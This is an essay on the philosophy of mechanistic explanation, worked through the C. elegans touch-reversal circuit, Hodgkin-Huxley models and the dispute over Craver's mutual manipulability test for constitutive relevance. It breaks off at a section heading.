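# What makes a mechanistic explanation explanatory: relevant parts, contrasts and the dispute over ontic explanation

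## Mechanisms, phenomena and the question of relevance

A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by describing its parts, what those parts do, and how they are arranged in space and time. Biologists use mechanistic explanations for how cells make proteins and how the heart pumps blood. Philosophers of science were slow to take an interest. For much of the twentieth century, their standard view was that explaining something means deriving it from a law of nature, which suited physics better than biology. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005, *Explanation*) searched the titles of journal articles and found 302 that contained both "mechanism" and "protein synthesis", but none that contained both "law" and "protein synthesis".

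From the 1990s, a group of philosophers known as the "new mechanists" set out to describe what biologists were actually doing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), nearly all of them came through programmes in the history and philosophy of science at Chicago or Pittsburgh. This background helps explain their habit of arguing from detailed scientific cases. They hold that to describe the mechanism for something is to explain it. But a complete inventory of a system's parts would explain very little, so they need an account of which parts belong in the description.

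### The worm's reversal

In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) use the example of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long whose nervous system biologists have mapped cell by cell. The worm backs away if someone strokes it lightly near the head with a hair.

Biologists can trace most of this response, and Schafer (2014) reviews the evidence in *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans*. Three neurons detect a light touch on the front half of the body: ALML and ALMR, a left and right pair, and AVM, a single cell. The touch sets off an electrical signal in them, probably by forcing open ion channels in the cell membrane. The signal passes to AVD, a pair of interneurons (cells that link other neurons). Together with two other pairs, AVA and AVE, the AVD cells promote backward crawling by acting on motor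 neurons of the VA and DA classes, which make the muscles contract in waves.

Much of this picture goes back to Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues (1985), in *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans*. They worked out the wiring from electron micrographs of thin slices of the worm, then killed the precursors of particular cells with a laser and watched how the resulting animals behaved. They counted 85 cells in the pathways for touch-induced movement: six touch receptors, five pairs of interneurons and 69 motor neurons. An adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, so more than 200 lie outside these pathways, as do the gut and the gonad.

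### What a mechanism is

The worm backs away when touched. This is the phenomenon, meaning the behaviour or capacity of a system that someone wants to explain. Philosophers call what needs explaining the explanandum and what explains it the explanans, which here is an account of neurons, muscles and what they do.

Three definitions of "mechanism" shaped the early debate. One of them, from *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), defines a mechanism as a set of entities and activities whose organisation makes them "productive of regular changes" between a set-up condition and a termination condition. Entities are things, such as neurons and channels. Activities are what the things do, such as opening, binding and repelling. Machamer and colleagues insist on both because they think a list of things and their changing properties leaves out how each stage brings about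 the next. If a diagram shows a mechanism as A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities, and the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can say which activity an arrow stands for.

Stuart Glennan had already proposed in 1996 that a mechanism is a complex system whose parts produce a behaviour by interacting according to direct causal laws. Machamer and colleagues objected that such laws are rare in biology. For instance, no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA. In *Rethinking mechanistic explanation* (2002), Glennan replaced the laws with "direct, invariant, change-relating generalizations". These describe how a change in one part alters another, and they need to hold only over some range of interference with the parts.

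Bechtel and Abrahamsen define a mechanism as "a structure performing a function" through its component parts, their operations, and the organisation of both. In their example, the heart, the chambers contract and relax and the valves stop blood from flowing back, but the heart works only if the timing is right. They prefer "operation" to "activity" because an operation acts on something, as an enzyme acts on its substrate. They also worry that talk of set-up and termination makes people picture a linear sequence, when many mechanisms respond continuously to a larger mechanism around them.

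These disagreements are fairly small. Campaner (2013), in *Mechanistic and Neo-mechanistic Accounts of Causation*, regards the three definitions as compatible, each stressing a different aspect of the same thing. All three include parts, what the parts do, their organisation, and something the organised parts bring about. Organisation distinguishes a mechanism from a heap. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a sandpile, whose mass is the sum of the masses of its grains however they are arranged, with a mantle clock, whose parts work only in the right places and the right order.

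Many new mechanists have since adopted a minimal definition: a mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for a phenomenon. The definition omits regularity, because some mechanisms may run only once, and function, because some serve no purpose. A component is a part or activity that belongs to the mechanism for a given phenomenon. ALML is a component of the mechanism for the worm's reversal. A cell in the gonad is also part of the worm, but it doesn't help explain the reversal.

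### A mechanism is always for something

Craver and colleagues write that there is "no mechanism of the worm" or of its nervous system, only mechanisms for the various things that each of them does. A stopped clock has working parts only in a derivative sense, because people identify them by imagining the clock running and picking out the parts that would matter to that.

Which parts belong to a mechanism depends on the phenomenon being explained. A worm that bumps into an obstacle nose first backs away, much as it does after a touch further back. Yet this response relies mainly on different sensory neurons, ASH and FLP, and Schafer reports that killing both types nearly abolishes it. A touch behind the nose also suppresses the side-to-side head movements that a crawling worm normally makes, which a touch on the nose does not do. The suppression requires a pair of interneurons, RIM, that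 inhibit the neck muscles and the motor neurons supplying them. A single stroke of the hair therefore produces two phenomena, the reversal and the suppression of head movements, and a biologist who asks for "the mechanism" of the touch response has to choose between them.

A worm's response also depends on what it is already doing. The experiments in *Inhibitory feedback from the motor circuit gates mechanosensory processing in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023) used light to stimulate interneurons that can trigger a reversal. For every type tested except AVA, a reversal was less likely if the worm was beginning to turn. "Reverses when touched" is therefore shorthand, and a careful statement of the phenomenon would include what the worm was doing at the time.

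### Earlier causes and inner parts

In a 1984 book on scientific explanation, the philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished two ways of placing an event in the causal structure of the world. An etiological explanation cites the earlier processes and interactions that led to the event. A constitutive explanation describes the event's internal causal structure, the organised parts and activities that make it up. Campaner describes the difference as one between asking how a phenomenon originated and why it works the way it does.

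When a heated balloon expands, the etiological explanation is the earlier rise in temperature. The constitutive explanation is that the molecules inside move faster on average and strike the wall with greater total force. An etiological explanation of the worm's reversal might cite the hair that brushed it. If the question is why such worms respond to touch at all, the explanation might cite their development and evolution. The constitutive explanation of the reversal is the account of touch neurons, interneurons, motor neurons and muscles.

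The same cell can figure in both, depending on what needs explaining. If the explanandum is the backward movement alone, the firing of ALML is one of its earlier causes. If the explanandum is the whole response, from the touch to the crawling, the firing is part of that response. Confusing these two explananda makes the later arguments about causes and components much harder to follow.

Salmon said little about constitutive explanation. Carl Craver took it up in the 2000s, along with the problem of constitutive relevance. A part's activity is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon when it is a component of the mechanism for that phenomenon.

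### Levels

Components often have components of their own. The worm's reversal consists of neurons signalling and muscles contracting, and a neuron's signalling consists of channels opening and charged particles moving. Each step down goes from a whole to its working parts. New mechanists call these steps levels, using the word more narrowly than scientists often do.

One thing is at a lower mechanistic level than another only if it is a component of that thing, or a component of one of its components. Mechanistic levels are therefore not layers of the universe, with all cells in one and all molecules in the one below. The channels in ALML are at a lower level than the reversal. There is no answer to whether they are at a lower level than a given cell in the gonad, because neither belongs to a mechanism for what the other does. Size does not determine level, since two components of very different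 sizes can be at the same level of one mechanism.

How far down an explanation should go varies with the science. Machamer and colleagues observe that each field stops at the components it treats as unproblematic, which in molecular biology are molecules and ions. They call this "bottoming out" and tie it to the interests and training of the people giving the explanation.

Levels of a mechanism are related as whole to part, so nothing at one level causes anything at another level of the same mechanism. Craver and colleagues base this on David Lewis's principle that a cause and its effect must be distinct and must not overlap. The firing of ALML is part of the worm's whole response to touch, so neither can cause the other. But the firing can cause later stages of the response, such as the activity of AVD.

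### Causal relevance and ideal interventions

Most writers in this debate borrow their account of causation from the philosopher James Woodward. On his account, one variable is causally relevant to another if and only if someone could change the value of the second by intervening on the first. Let *T* be 1 when the worm's front touch neurons are active and 0 when they are not, and let *R* be 1 when the worm crawls backward and 0 when it does not. Then *T* is causally relevant to *R* if switching *T* from 0 to 1, or back, would change *R*.

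The intervention must be ideal. An ideal intervention on *T* with respect to *R* is a change to *T* that affects *R*, if at all, only through *T*. In a diagram, the only path from the intervention *I* to *R* must be *I* → *T* → *R*.

*Microbial Light-Activatable Proton Pumps as Neuronal Inhibitors to Functionally Dissect Neuronal Networks* (2012) describes an experiment close to this one, using worms whose touch neurons carry a light-sensitive protein. Light on the second quarter of the body activates AVM and the two ALM cells, and the worm reverses although nothing has touched it. If the lamp also heated the worm's head, however, the result would prove little. The FLP neurons respond to harmful heat and might make the worm back away, which would change *R* by a route that bypassed *T*. Shining the same light on worms without the protein would test for that. In a further experiment, the researchers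 added a protein that let them inhibit the interneurons with green light. This weakened the reversal, as expected if the touch neurons act through those cells.

Results like these establish causal relevance between distinct things, here the activity of some neurons and a later movement. Constitutive relevance relates a part to the whole that contains it, and Woodward's definition was not designed for that relation. In 2007, Craver tried to extend the definition with mutual manipulability, a test of whether changing the part changes the whole and changing the whole changes the part.

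### Sorting the parts

All the definitions of mechanism use a term that limits a mechanism to its relevant parts, but they give no test of relevance. Entities and activities are "productive" of changes, or parts are "responsible" for a phenomenon. Bechtel and Abrahamsen say that component parts are those that "figure in producing a phenomenon of interest", which is true but doesn't help someone decide whether a particular neuron is one of them.

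The sixth touch neuron, PVM, shows that location and timing are unreliable clues to whether a part is relevant. When something lightly touches the worm behind its middle, PVM responds, and the worm speeds up and moves forward. Yet Schafer reports that PVM is neither necessary nor sufficient for this escape. It may matter to something else, since it expresses a gene that affects how worms get used to repeated touch.

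Being necessary for a phenomenon is not enough to make something relevant to its explanation. A worm whose cells had run out of energy would not back away from a hair, but few people would cite its energy supply to explain why it normally does. Machamer and colleagues count available energy among the enabling conditions in a mechanism's set-up, and note that textbook descriptions usually leave such conditions out.

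Scientists sometimes draw a mechanism's boundary in more than one place. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) leaves four classes of neuron out of its main definitions of the forward and backward circuits, to keep the circuits small and mostly separate. It then repeats the analysis on the same wiring with those classes included, and the two circuits overlap far more.

An account of relevance must therefore answer three questions. The first is which parts of a system are components of the mechanism for a given phenomenon, and what evidence would show this. The second is what contrast the explanation has to address. Someone may ask why the worm went backward rather than forward, or why it went backward rather than staying still (philosophers call the first half of such a pair the fact and the second the foil). Muscle contraction occurs in crawling either way, so it seems much more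 relevant to the second request than to the first. The third question is whether the structure of the world alone determines the answers to the other two, as defenders of an "ontic" conception of explanation tend to hold, or whether they also depend on the representations and interests of the people who ask.

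## Why accurate descriptions and predictions can fail to explain

A flagpole and its shadow illustrate a problem with the view that explaining something means deriving it from a law of nature. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. Because light travels in straight lines, anyone who knows the pole's height *h* and the sun's angle *θ* can calculate the shadow's length *s* from *s* = *h* / tan *θ*. This derivation seems to explain the shadow. The same equation also gives the pole's height from the shadow's length, but nobody thinks the pole is 10 metres high because its shadow is 10 metres long. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, makes the same point about a pendulum. One equation relates its length to the period of its swing, but the length causes the period and not the reverse.

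A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because low air pressure causes both. Requiring the regularity to hold in hypothetical cases too doesn't rule the barometer out as an explanation, since, as Craver points out, it is true that if the barometer were falling, a storm would be on its way. Considering an ideal intervention does rule it out. Jamming or moving the needle would not change the weather, just as lengthening a pole's shadow with a lamp would not change the pole's height.

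The ideal gas law, *pV* = *nRT*, is a harder case. It relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas (*R* is a constant), and it holds under intervention, since heating a balloon makes it swell. Siegel and Craver, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, accept that the law helps explain why Anna's balloon popped when she heated it with a hair dryer. But if someone asks why gases expand when heated, citing the law only restates, in exact terms, that they do. Siegel and Craver compare this to saying that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to send people to sleep.

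Brain scans can mislead in another way. When someone performs a memory task, blood flow rises in certain brain regions, perhaps so regularly that an observer could tell from the scan when the person is remembering. But the extra blood follows the activity of neurons in those regions, which may only be responding to the neurons responsible for remembering. Siegel and Craver warn that experiments on such a region can also mislead. Removing it might abolish the memory because neighbouring tissue swells, and stimulating it might bring a memory back because the stimulation spreads.

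### Craver's grades of model

Craver grades models by how much of a mechanism they describe and how well the description fits the actual mechanism. The models that describe the least are phenomenal models, which match a system's inputs to its outputs and treat everything in between as a black box. Ptolemy's circles upon circles predicted where the planets would appear, and Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. Neither describes what makes the planets move or the hydrogen emit that light.

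A mechanism sketch describes some of the parts, activities or organisation but leaves gaps, often hidden by filler terms such as "activate", "process" and "encode". Saying that a brain region "encodes" memories names a job without describing how any cells do it. Craver accepts filler terms that everyone recognises as placeholders, or that scientists can now replace with a known mechanism, as they can for "coding" in DNA. Otherwise, people can forget the gap and think they understand. An ideally complete description is the opposite extreme from a sketch, and Craver thinks it would be too unwieldy to use.

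The other scale runs from how-possibly to how-actually models. A how-possibly model describes parts and activities that could produce the phenomenon, but there isn't good evidence that the system contains them. For example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. A how-actually model describes the parts, activities and organisation that do produce the phenomenon. How-plausibly models lie in between and fit what scientists know so far.

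Craver has a practical answer to the objection that Ptolemy's model does explain the planets' paths and that he is merely restricting the word "explain". He says that knowing the mechanism helps people see when the usual pattern will break down. He cites Daniel Povinelli's experiments, in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Three of seven learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut. They kept doing this even after Povinelli turned the tube over, which put the trap on top, where it was harmless. They had learned a rule that worked, but apparently didn't understand why. This is a good reason to want more than a phenomenal model, but it doesn't show that such a model explains nothing, and Craver ends by calling phenomenal models "at best shallow explanations".

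### Hodgkin and Huxley's equations

The most disputed example comes from Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1963 for their work on the giant nerve fibre of the squid. They studied the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a neuron. At rest, the voltage across a typical neuron's membrane is between −60 and −70 millivolts. During the pulse it shoots up to about +35 as sodium ions flow in, then drops back as potassium ions flow out. Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 equation adds up the currents that cross the membrane:

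*I* = *C* d*V*/d*t* + *G*ₖ*n*⁴(*V* − *V*ₖ) + *G*ₙₐ*m*³*h*(*V* − *V*ₙₐ) + *G*ₗ(*V* − *V*ₗ)

The first term is the current that charges the membrane. The others are the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leakage of other ions. Each of these ionic currents is a conductance (how easily the ions cross) multiplied by the difference between the present voltage and the voltage at which that ion would stop flowing. *G*ₖ is the membrane's maximum potassium conductance. The variable *n* ranges from 0 to 1 depending on voltage and time, and *n*⁴ is the fraction of that maximum available at a given moment. When *n* is 0.5, the membrane conducts potassium at a sixteenth of its maximum. The variables *m* and *h* together determine the fraction for sodium.

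The equations reproduced the shape, height and threshold of the pulse, its speed along the fibre, and the short period afterwards when the neuron is hard to excite again. But Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the equations were only "an empirical description of the time-course of the changes in permeability", and that very different equations might have done as well. They used two variables for sodium because this made the curves easier to fit. They also considered a possible mechanism in which three activating particles moved across the membrane and a fourth could block the ions. They had no evidence for these particles, so Craver classes the idea as a how-possibly model.

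Craver allows that Hodgkin and Huxley had a good sketch of the mechanism. They knew that ions crossed the membrane and that its permeability changed during the pulse, which partly explains the pulse. But they could not say why the permeability changed with voltage. Their papers never mention ion channels, according to the review *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*.

In the 1960s Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong proposed that ions pass through protein pores with gates that open and close. Hille recalled that at Biophysical Society meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to say first that it implied no mechanism. In Craver's terms, they would accept the word only as filler. *Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective* reports that Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann confirmed the existence of channels in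 1976 using patch clamping, and that a potassium channel was crystallised in 1998. The potassium channel has four subunits that change shape as it opens, which fits *n*⁴, but they don't move across the membrane. A ball of protein on a chain can also swing into a channel's mouth and plug it.

Craver thinks a how-actually model should also account for side effects. When a sodium channel opens, a tiny amount of charge moves within the channel. This "gating charge" seems to play no part in the neuron's signalling, but biologists can use it to choose between models that predict the same pulse.

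### Leaving things out on purpose

Levy (2014), in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, thinks Craver mistakes an abstraction for a sketch. A sketch omits details that would improve the explanation, usually because nobody knows them yet, while an abstraction omits details because they don't matter to the question. On Levy's reading, Hodgkin and Huxley treated the membrane as a large collection of gates, each of which is either open or closed and responds to voltage partly by chance and independently of the others. A single gate switches abruptly, but many together produce a smooth current. This explains how events at individual gates add up to a pulse in the whole cell, whatever the gates are made of.

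Hodgkin and Huxley had some evidence for this picture. They could not detect the distinctive electrical trace that carrier molecules would have left if they had moved the ions across. They also found that temperature affected how fast the conductance rose but not its maximum, as expected if warmth made gates open faster without adding more gates. Stronger evidence came in 1980, when Sigworth and Neher published recordings from single sodium channels. The currents switched on and off in steps, and several hundred of them added together resembled a whole-cell current. Seeing this did not require knowing the channel's structure. Levy also notes that immediately after their cautious remark, Hodgkin and Huxley described the permeability changes as "a sufficient explanation" of the phenomena their equations fitted.

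Although Craver and Levy reach different conclusions, they agree that the Hodgkin-Huxley model doesn't explain why conductance changes with voltage, and that it contributes to explaining the pulse. Craver has a point about the history, since Hodgkin later recalled that he and Huxley settled for a "more pedestrian aim" once they realised that electrical data could not identify the molecular mechanism. But Levy's distinction doesn't depend on what they had hoped for, because even a perfect description of one channel would not explain how thousands of them produce a smooth pulse.

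### Mapping a model onto a mechanism

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned the contrast between describing and explaining into a formal requirement, the model-to-mechanism-mapping constraint or "3M". A successful explanatory model in cognitive or systems neuroscience must meet two conditions:

- (a) The model's variables correspond to components, activities, properties and organisational features of the mechanism that produces, maintains or underlies the phenomenon.
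- (b) The dependencies that the model posits among those variables, which may be mathematical, correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's components, which may be quantifiable.

In a separate paper from 2011, Kaplan required only that at least one variable in a model match a component of the mechanism and at least one dependency match a causal relation. Hodgkin and Huxley's model seems to meet this weak requirement, since its current terms correspond to real flows of ions. The requirement then excludes little besides pure black-box models.

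Its main targets were dynamical models, which describe how the state of a whole system changes over time. Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero had argued that such a model explains a phenomenon if it describes it accurately and predicts what would have happened in other circumstances. The barometer example shows why that isn't enough. Ross (2015) offers a better argument in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*.

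Some neurons fire slowly in response to a weak current and speed up smoothly as the current grows. Physiologists have found this "class I" behaviour in the motor neurons of crustaceans, in the rat hippocampus and in most neurons of the mammalian cortex. These cells differ greatly in their channels, and there are more than 100 kinds of potassium channel alone. Neuroscientists wanted to know why such different cells behave alike. In 1986 Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell proved that all models which pass from rest to firing in a certain way, as models of class I neurons do, reduce to one equation:

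*θ*′ = (1 − cos *θ*) + (1 + cos *θ*)*r*

Here *θ* is a position on a circle that represents the neuron's cycle of rest, threshold, spike and recovery. The input is *r*. When *r* is negative, *θ* settles at a resting point. When *r* is positive, *θ* keeps going round, and each lap is one spike. A lap takes π/√*r* in the model's units of time, so the firing rate rises smoothly from zero as *r* increases, as it does in class I neurons.

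Ross argues that neither symbol corresponds to a component, because *r* is an input and *θ* is the state of the whole neuron. The model therefore fails Kaplan and Craver's requirement. But the equation, together with the mathematical steps that reduce each detailed model to it, explains why the differences between the cells don't matter. Ross grants that the equation alone might be mere description, and that a mechanism can explain why any one neuron shows class I behaviour. The example is therefore strong evidence against the claim that all explanations in neuroscience are mechanistic, but much weaker evidence against the requirement as a standard for explaining how a particular neuron works.

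### The exchange over phenomenological laws

In 2017 and 2018, James Woodward and Michael Rescorla made the broader argument that if an explanation must describe a mechanism, mechanists have to reject many good explanations that leave the mechanism out. Rescorla's main example was Bayesian models of perception, which treat seeing as combining information from the light that reaches the eye with prior expectations about the world. Woodward's main example was network models of how people recall a whole memory from part of it.

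Siegel and Craver reply that the complaint conflates etiological explanation, which describes earlier causes of a phenomenon, with constitutive explanation, which describes relevant features of the mechanism underlying it. They accept that a model explains if it does either. If John sees a green circle, a Bayesian model can help explain why by showing how his perception would have differed with other light or other past experience. It can't explain why his visual system roughly follows Bayes's rule, since that is what it describes. A memory model provides some constitutive explanation if it captures how the real network is organised, even without the details of the cells, but none if it matches only inputs and outputs.

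This concession requires little change to their position, because Craver and Kaplan had already adopted Woodward's account of causal relevance. Siegel and Craver suspect that the critics were answering Salmon, who held that the gas law explains nothing because it leaves out the molecules' collisions. But the critics had some grounds for their reading, since Kaplan and Craver had written that models in neuroscience have explanatory force "to the extent, and only to the extent" that they reveal a mechanism's causal structure. After the clarification, anyone who wants to dismiss a Bayesian or dynamical model as unexplanatory must first say what it is supposed to explain.

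### Franklin-Hall's challenge

Even for constitutive explanation, describing a mechanism accurately may not be enough. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall considers a neuron's capacity to release neurotransmitter, a chemical signal, at one end after receiving some at the other. In the textbook explanation, channels open one after another along the membrane until calcium enters and triggers the release. Franklin-Hall constructs three rival models that are also accurate and describe organised parts, but nobody would accept them as good explanations.

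In one model, the arriving chemical makes the membrane vibrate, and calcium enters after the vibration. The vibration is only a side effect, so mechanists would object that the model fails to cite causes. Some mechanists, including Peter Machamer and James Bogen, identify causes with activities but hold that nothing informative can be said about what all activities have in common. Franklin-Hall thinks this leaves only a list of whatever scientists take seriously. Craver, Kaplan and Glennan instead rely on Woodward's account, which excludes the vibration because the calcium would still enter if someone damped the vibration and changed nothing else. Franklin-Hall finds this reasonable but credits Woodward's theory of causation, not the mechanists.

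Another model describes every atom in the neuron. It includes real causes, but in far more detail than any biologist would want. Many mechanists say that an explanation should describe the components one level down. Franklin-Hall asks why it should stop there, if opening the first black box was an improvement. Siegel and Craver point to work on causal explanation, such as Stephen Yablo's idea that a cause should be proportional to its effect. If a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, it pecks at a scarlet chip because the chip is red, and the exact shade doesn't matter. Similarly, many arrangements of atoms would lead to the same release of neurotransmitter. Siegel and Craver consider it an open question whether such ideas about causes also apply to components, and Franklin-Hall has criticised Woodward's version elsewhere.

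"One level down" also has no clear meaning until someone says which parts count as components. The remaining model divides the neuron crosswise into four chunks, each of which changes the state of the next. The chunks exist and the causal claims are true. Craver's 2006 paper lists several marks of a real part: it has a stable cluster of properties, different instruments can detect it, experimenters can use it to change other things, and it exists under normal conditions. Franklin-Hall argues that a quarter of a neuron meets all of these. An electron microscope, for instance, records the material's density at different places, and the scientist who reads the image decides where one component ends and another begins. Franklin-Hall also objects that if mechanists defer to the parts each field accepts, they only report what scientists do.

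Most proposed answers to this point are accounts of constitutive relevance. They include Craver's mutual manipulability, the matched interlevel experiments that Craver, Glennan and Povich proposed in 2021, and Baumgartner and Casini's 2017 account, which separates constitution from causation. Franklin-Hall argues that quarter-neurons pass the mutual manipulability test. The newer accounts may not exclude them either, because they mainly aim to separate parts that contribute to a phenomenon from parts that don't, and a quarter of a neuron does contribute. A biologist could learn from these accounts that something in a stretch of neuron matters and still not know where to draw the boundaries of the relevant part.

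## Mutual manipulability as a test of which parts belong

To find out which neurons make the worm reverse, a biologist can interfere with some of its neurons and watch how it moves, or touch the worm and watch how its neurons respond. In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Craver turned this practice into a test he called mutual manipulability.

He writes X for the part, φ for what it does, S for the whole system and ψ for what the system does. For the worm, X might be the touch neuron ALML and φ-ing its firing, while S is the worm and ψ-ing its reversal when touched. Three conditions together are enough to show that X's φ-ing is constitutively relevant to S's ψ-ing:

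- X is part of S.
- In the conditions relevant to the request for explanation, some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing.
- In those same conditions, some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

Craver restates the two conditions about change in terms of Woodward's ideal interventions:

- (CR1) If an ideal intervention sets φ to the value φ₁, then ψ takes the value *f*(φ₁).
- (CR2) If an ideal intervention sets ψ to the value ψ₁, then φ takes the value *g*(ψ₁).

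CR1 is the bottom-up condition and CR2 is the top-down condition. The functions *f* and *g* allow for graded responses as well as switching on and off. Both conditions require only that *some* change have an effect, so ALML can meet them even if many small changes in its firing make no difference to the worm.

Being a part is not enough to make something a component, since hubcaps are parts of a car but don't help it run. Manipulation in both directions is not enough either. A room's temperature switches a heater on and off, and the heater changes the temperature, but neither is a component of the other. The parthood condition excludes such loops, but it is harder to say what "part" means. Bert Leuridan, an early critic of the account, used a case of one organism living inside another to argue that being located inside a system is not enough to make something a part of it.

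### Three kinds of experiment

Craver based the test on three kinds of experiment that are common in neuroscience. In an interference experiment, someone removes or inhibits a part and observes the whole. A biologist might silence ALML, stroke the worm near the head and see whether it still backs away. Chalfie and colleagues' laser experiments were of this kind. In a stimulation experiment, someone excites a part and observes the whole, as researchers did when they used light to activate the worm's touch neurons. Both kinds are bottom-up and provide evidence for CR1.

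An activation experiment works from the top down and provides evidence for CR2. The biologist strokes the worm's head and records from ALML while the animal backs away. A deprivation experiment is also top-down, but the experimenter suppresses the behaviour of the whole and looks for changes in the parts. Craver leaves this kind aside because neuroscientists seldom use it.

Top-down and bottom-up evidence often come from different laboratories. *Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms* (Romero 2015) uses the example of face recognition. Brain scans show strong activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain, when people look at pictures of faces. Patients with damage there can lose the ability to recognise familiar faces. The scans are top-down evidence and the injuries are bottom-up evidence. Together they make a much stronger case that the region is part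 of the mechanism for recognising faces than either does alone.

### What each direction is meant to exclude

*Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness* (Harinen 2014) uses a bicycle's brakes to explain why the test needs both directions. Loosened mudguards can jam the calipers and stop the brake pads from reaching the rim. Changing the mudguards can therefore change the braking, but squeezing the brake lever doesn't loosen the mudguards. Braking lowers the speedometer's reading, but switching the speedometer off doesn't affect the brakes. The brake cable passes in both directions, since squeezing the lever moves it and jamming it disables the brakes.

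The speedometer is like what philosophers call a sterile effect, something the mechanism causes but that contributes nothing to the phenomenon. In the worm, the touch neuron PVM seems to be one, since it responds to touch but isn't needed for the escape. Researchers who only recorded from parts would wrongly include PVM in the mechanism.

Background conditions follow the same pattern as the mudguards. In Craver's example, people see the first letters of a word and complete it. They can't do this if their heart stops, but Craver holds that changing how they complete words can't change their heartbeat. The example isn't perfect, because a demanding task can quicken the pulse. Anyone excluding the heart from the mechanism would then have to explain why that change doesn't count.

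### Sufficient, or necessary as well?

Craver counts a part as relevant if manipulation works in both directions and as irrelevant if it works in neither. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter read him as saying that a part is irrelevant unless manipulation works in both directions. This makes mutual manipulability necessary as well as sufficient for relevance, so the test becomes a complete definition. The two readings differ only when manipulation works in just one direction. The part is then irrelevant on Baumgartner and Gebharter's reading, whereas Craver's two conditions leave its relevance undecided.

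| Changing the part changes the whole | Changing the whole changes the part | Craver's conditions | The critics' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Relevant | Relevant |
| Yes | No | Undecided | Irrelevant |
| No | Yes | Undecided | Irrelevant |
| No | No | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

Baumgartner and Gebharter think Craver's 2007 book clearly treats mutual manipulability as necessary for a part to be relevant. Craver and colleagues reply that the book repeatedly calls the condition sufficient, states it with "if" and not "only if", and gives counterexamples to its being necessary. They trace the misreading to a misplaced "not". Craver had written that a part is irrelevant if manipulation fails in both directions, which is weaker than saying that it is irrelevant if manipulation fails in at least one.

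Craver seems to be right about the wording. But his official conditions then leave it undecided whether things like the heartbeat or PVM belong, because manipulation works in only one direction for them. To exclude them, he needs either the stronger reading or further evidence.

The stronger reading would also exclude parts that plainly belong. Craver and colleagues mention the bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the spindle between the two pedal cranks. If the bracket is removed or its shape is altered, pedalling no longer moves the bicycle, but pedalling doesn't change the bracket, and the bicycle works only because the bracket stays as it is. The bracket therefore has the same pattern as the heartbeat. A kidney has the same pattern as PVM. It is active while the body regulates the concentration of the blood, yet removing it may make no measurable difference because the other kidney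 takes over. An experimenter could handle this case by also preventing the other kidney from compensating, a precaution of the kind Craver's account assumes, but no such precaution would help with the bracket.

### The charge of incoherence

The most serious objection is that nobody could carry out the top-down half of the test. Applied to the worm, one version of the argument has four premises:

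1. ALML's firing is part of the worm's whole response to touch.
2. Parts and wholes don't cause each other.
3. CR2 requires an ideal intervention on the whole response that changes ALML's firing.
4. If an ideal intervention on one variable changes another, the first variable causes the second.

Premises 3 and 4 imply that the worm's response causes ALML's firing, which premises 1 and 2 rule out. Romero presents the problem as a conflict between three popular views: Woodward's theory of causation, Craver's test, and the claim that there is no causation between a mechanism and its components. Any two of them seem to imply that the third is false.

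Baumgartner and Gebharter argue more directly that the required intervention is impossible. They start from the widely accepted claim that a phenomenon supervenes on its mechanism, meaning that the phenomenon can't change unless something in the mechanism changes too. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Cells at the base of the leaf suddenly release potassium ions, lose internal pressure and collapse. Anything that makes the leaf fold must also change at least one of these things. If *I* is the intervention, ψ the folding and φ the change in the cells, there are three ways in which *I* could be a cause of both:

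- (A) *I* → ψ → φ. The intervention changes the folding, which changes the cells.
- (B) *I* → φ → ψ. The intervention changes the cells, which changes the folding.
- (C) ψ ← *I* → φ. The intervention changes each of them separately.

In diagrams A and B, a whole causes its part or a part causes its whole, which premise 2 forbids. In diagram C, the intervention reaches the cells by a route that bypasses the folding, so it isn't an ideal intervention on the folding with respect to the cells. So neither touching the plant nor anything else that makes it fold can satisfy CR2. The argument targets CR2 and not CR1 because supervenience runs in only one direction, since a part can change while the whole stays the same. Craver and colleagues add that the argument doesn't need supervenience, because the overlap between a whole and its parts creates the same problem.

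How much damage this does depends on the question disputed earlier, whether mutual manipulability is necessary for relevance or only sufficient. If it is necessary and nothing can satisfy it, then no phenomenon has any components, a conclusion that Baumgartner and Gebharter draw and treat as a reduction to absurdity. If it is only sufficient, which is all Craver claims, mechanisms may still have components, but the test could never identify one.

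A blog post, *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, defends Craver by arguing that his critics ignore his own definition of an ideal intervention. Craver did adapt Woodward's definition, but his version also forbids an intervention on a part from changing the whole directly. Baumgartner and Gebharter point out that, as Leuridan showed, every intervention that meets Craver's definition also meets Woodward's. A different definition might have helped, but Craver's doesn't seem different enough.

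### Leuridan's way out

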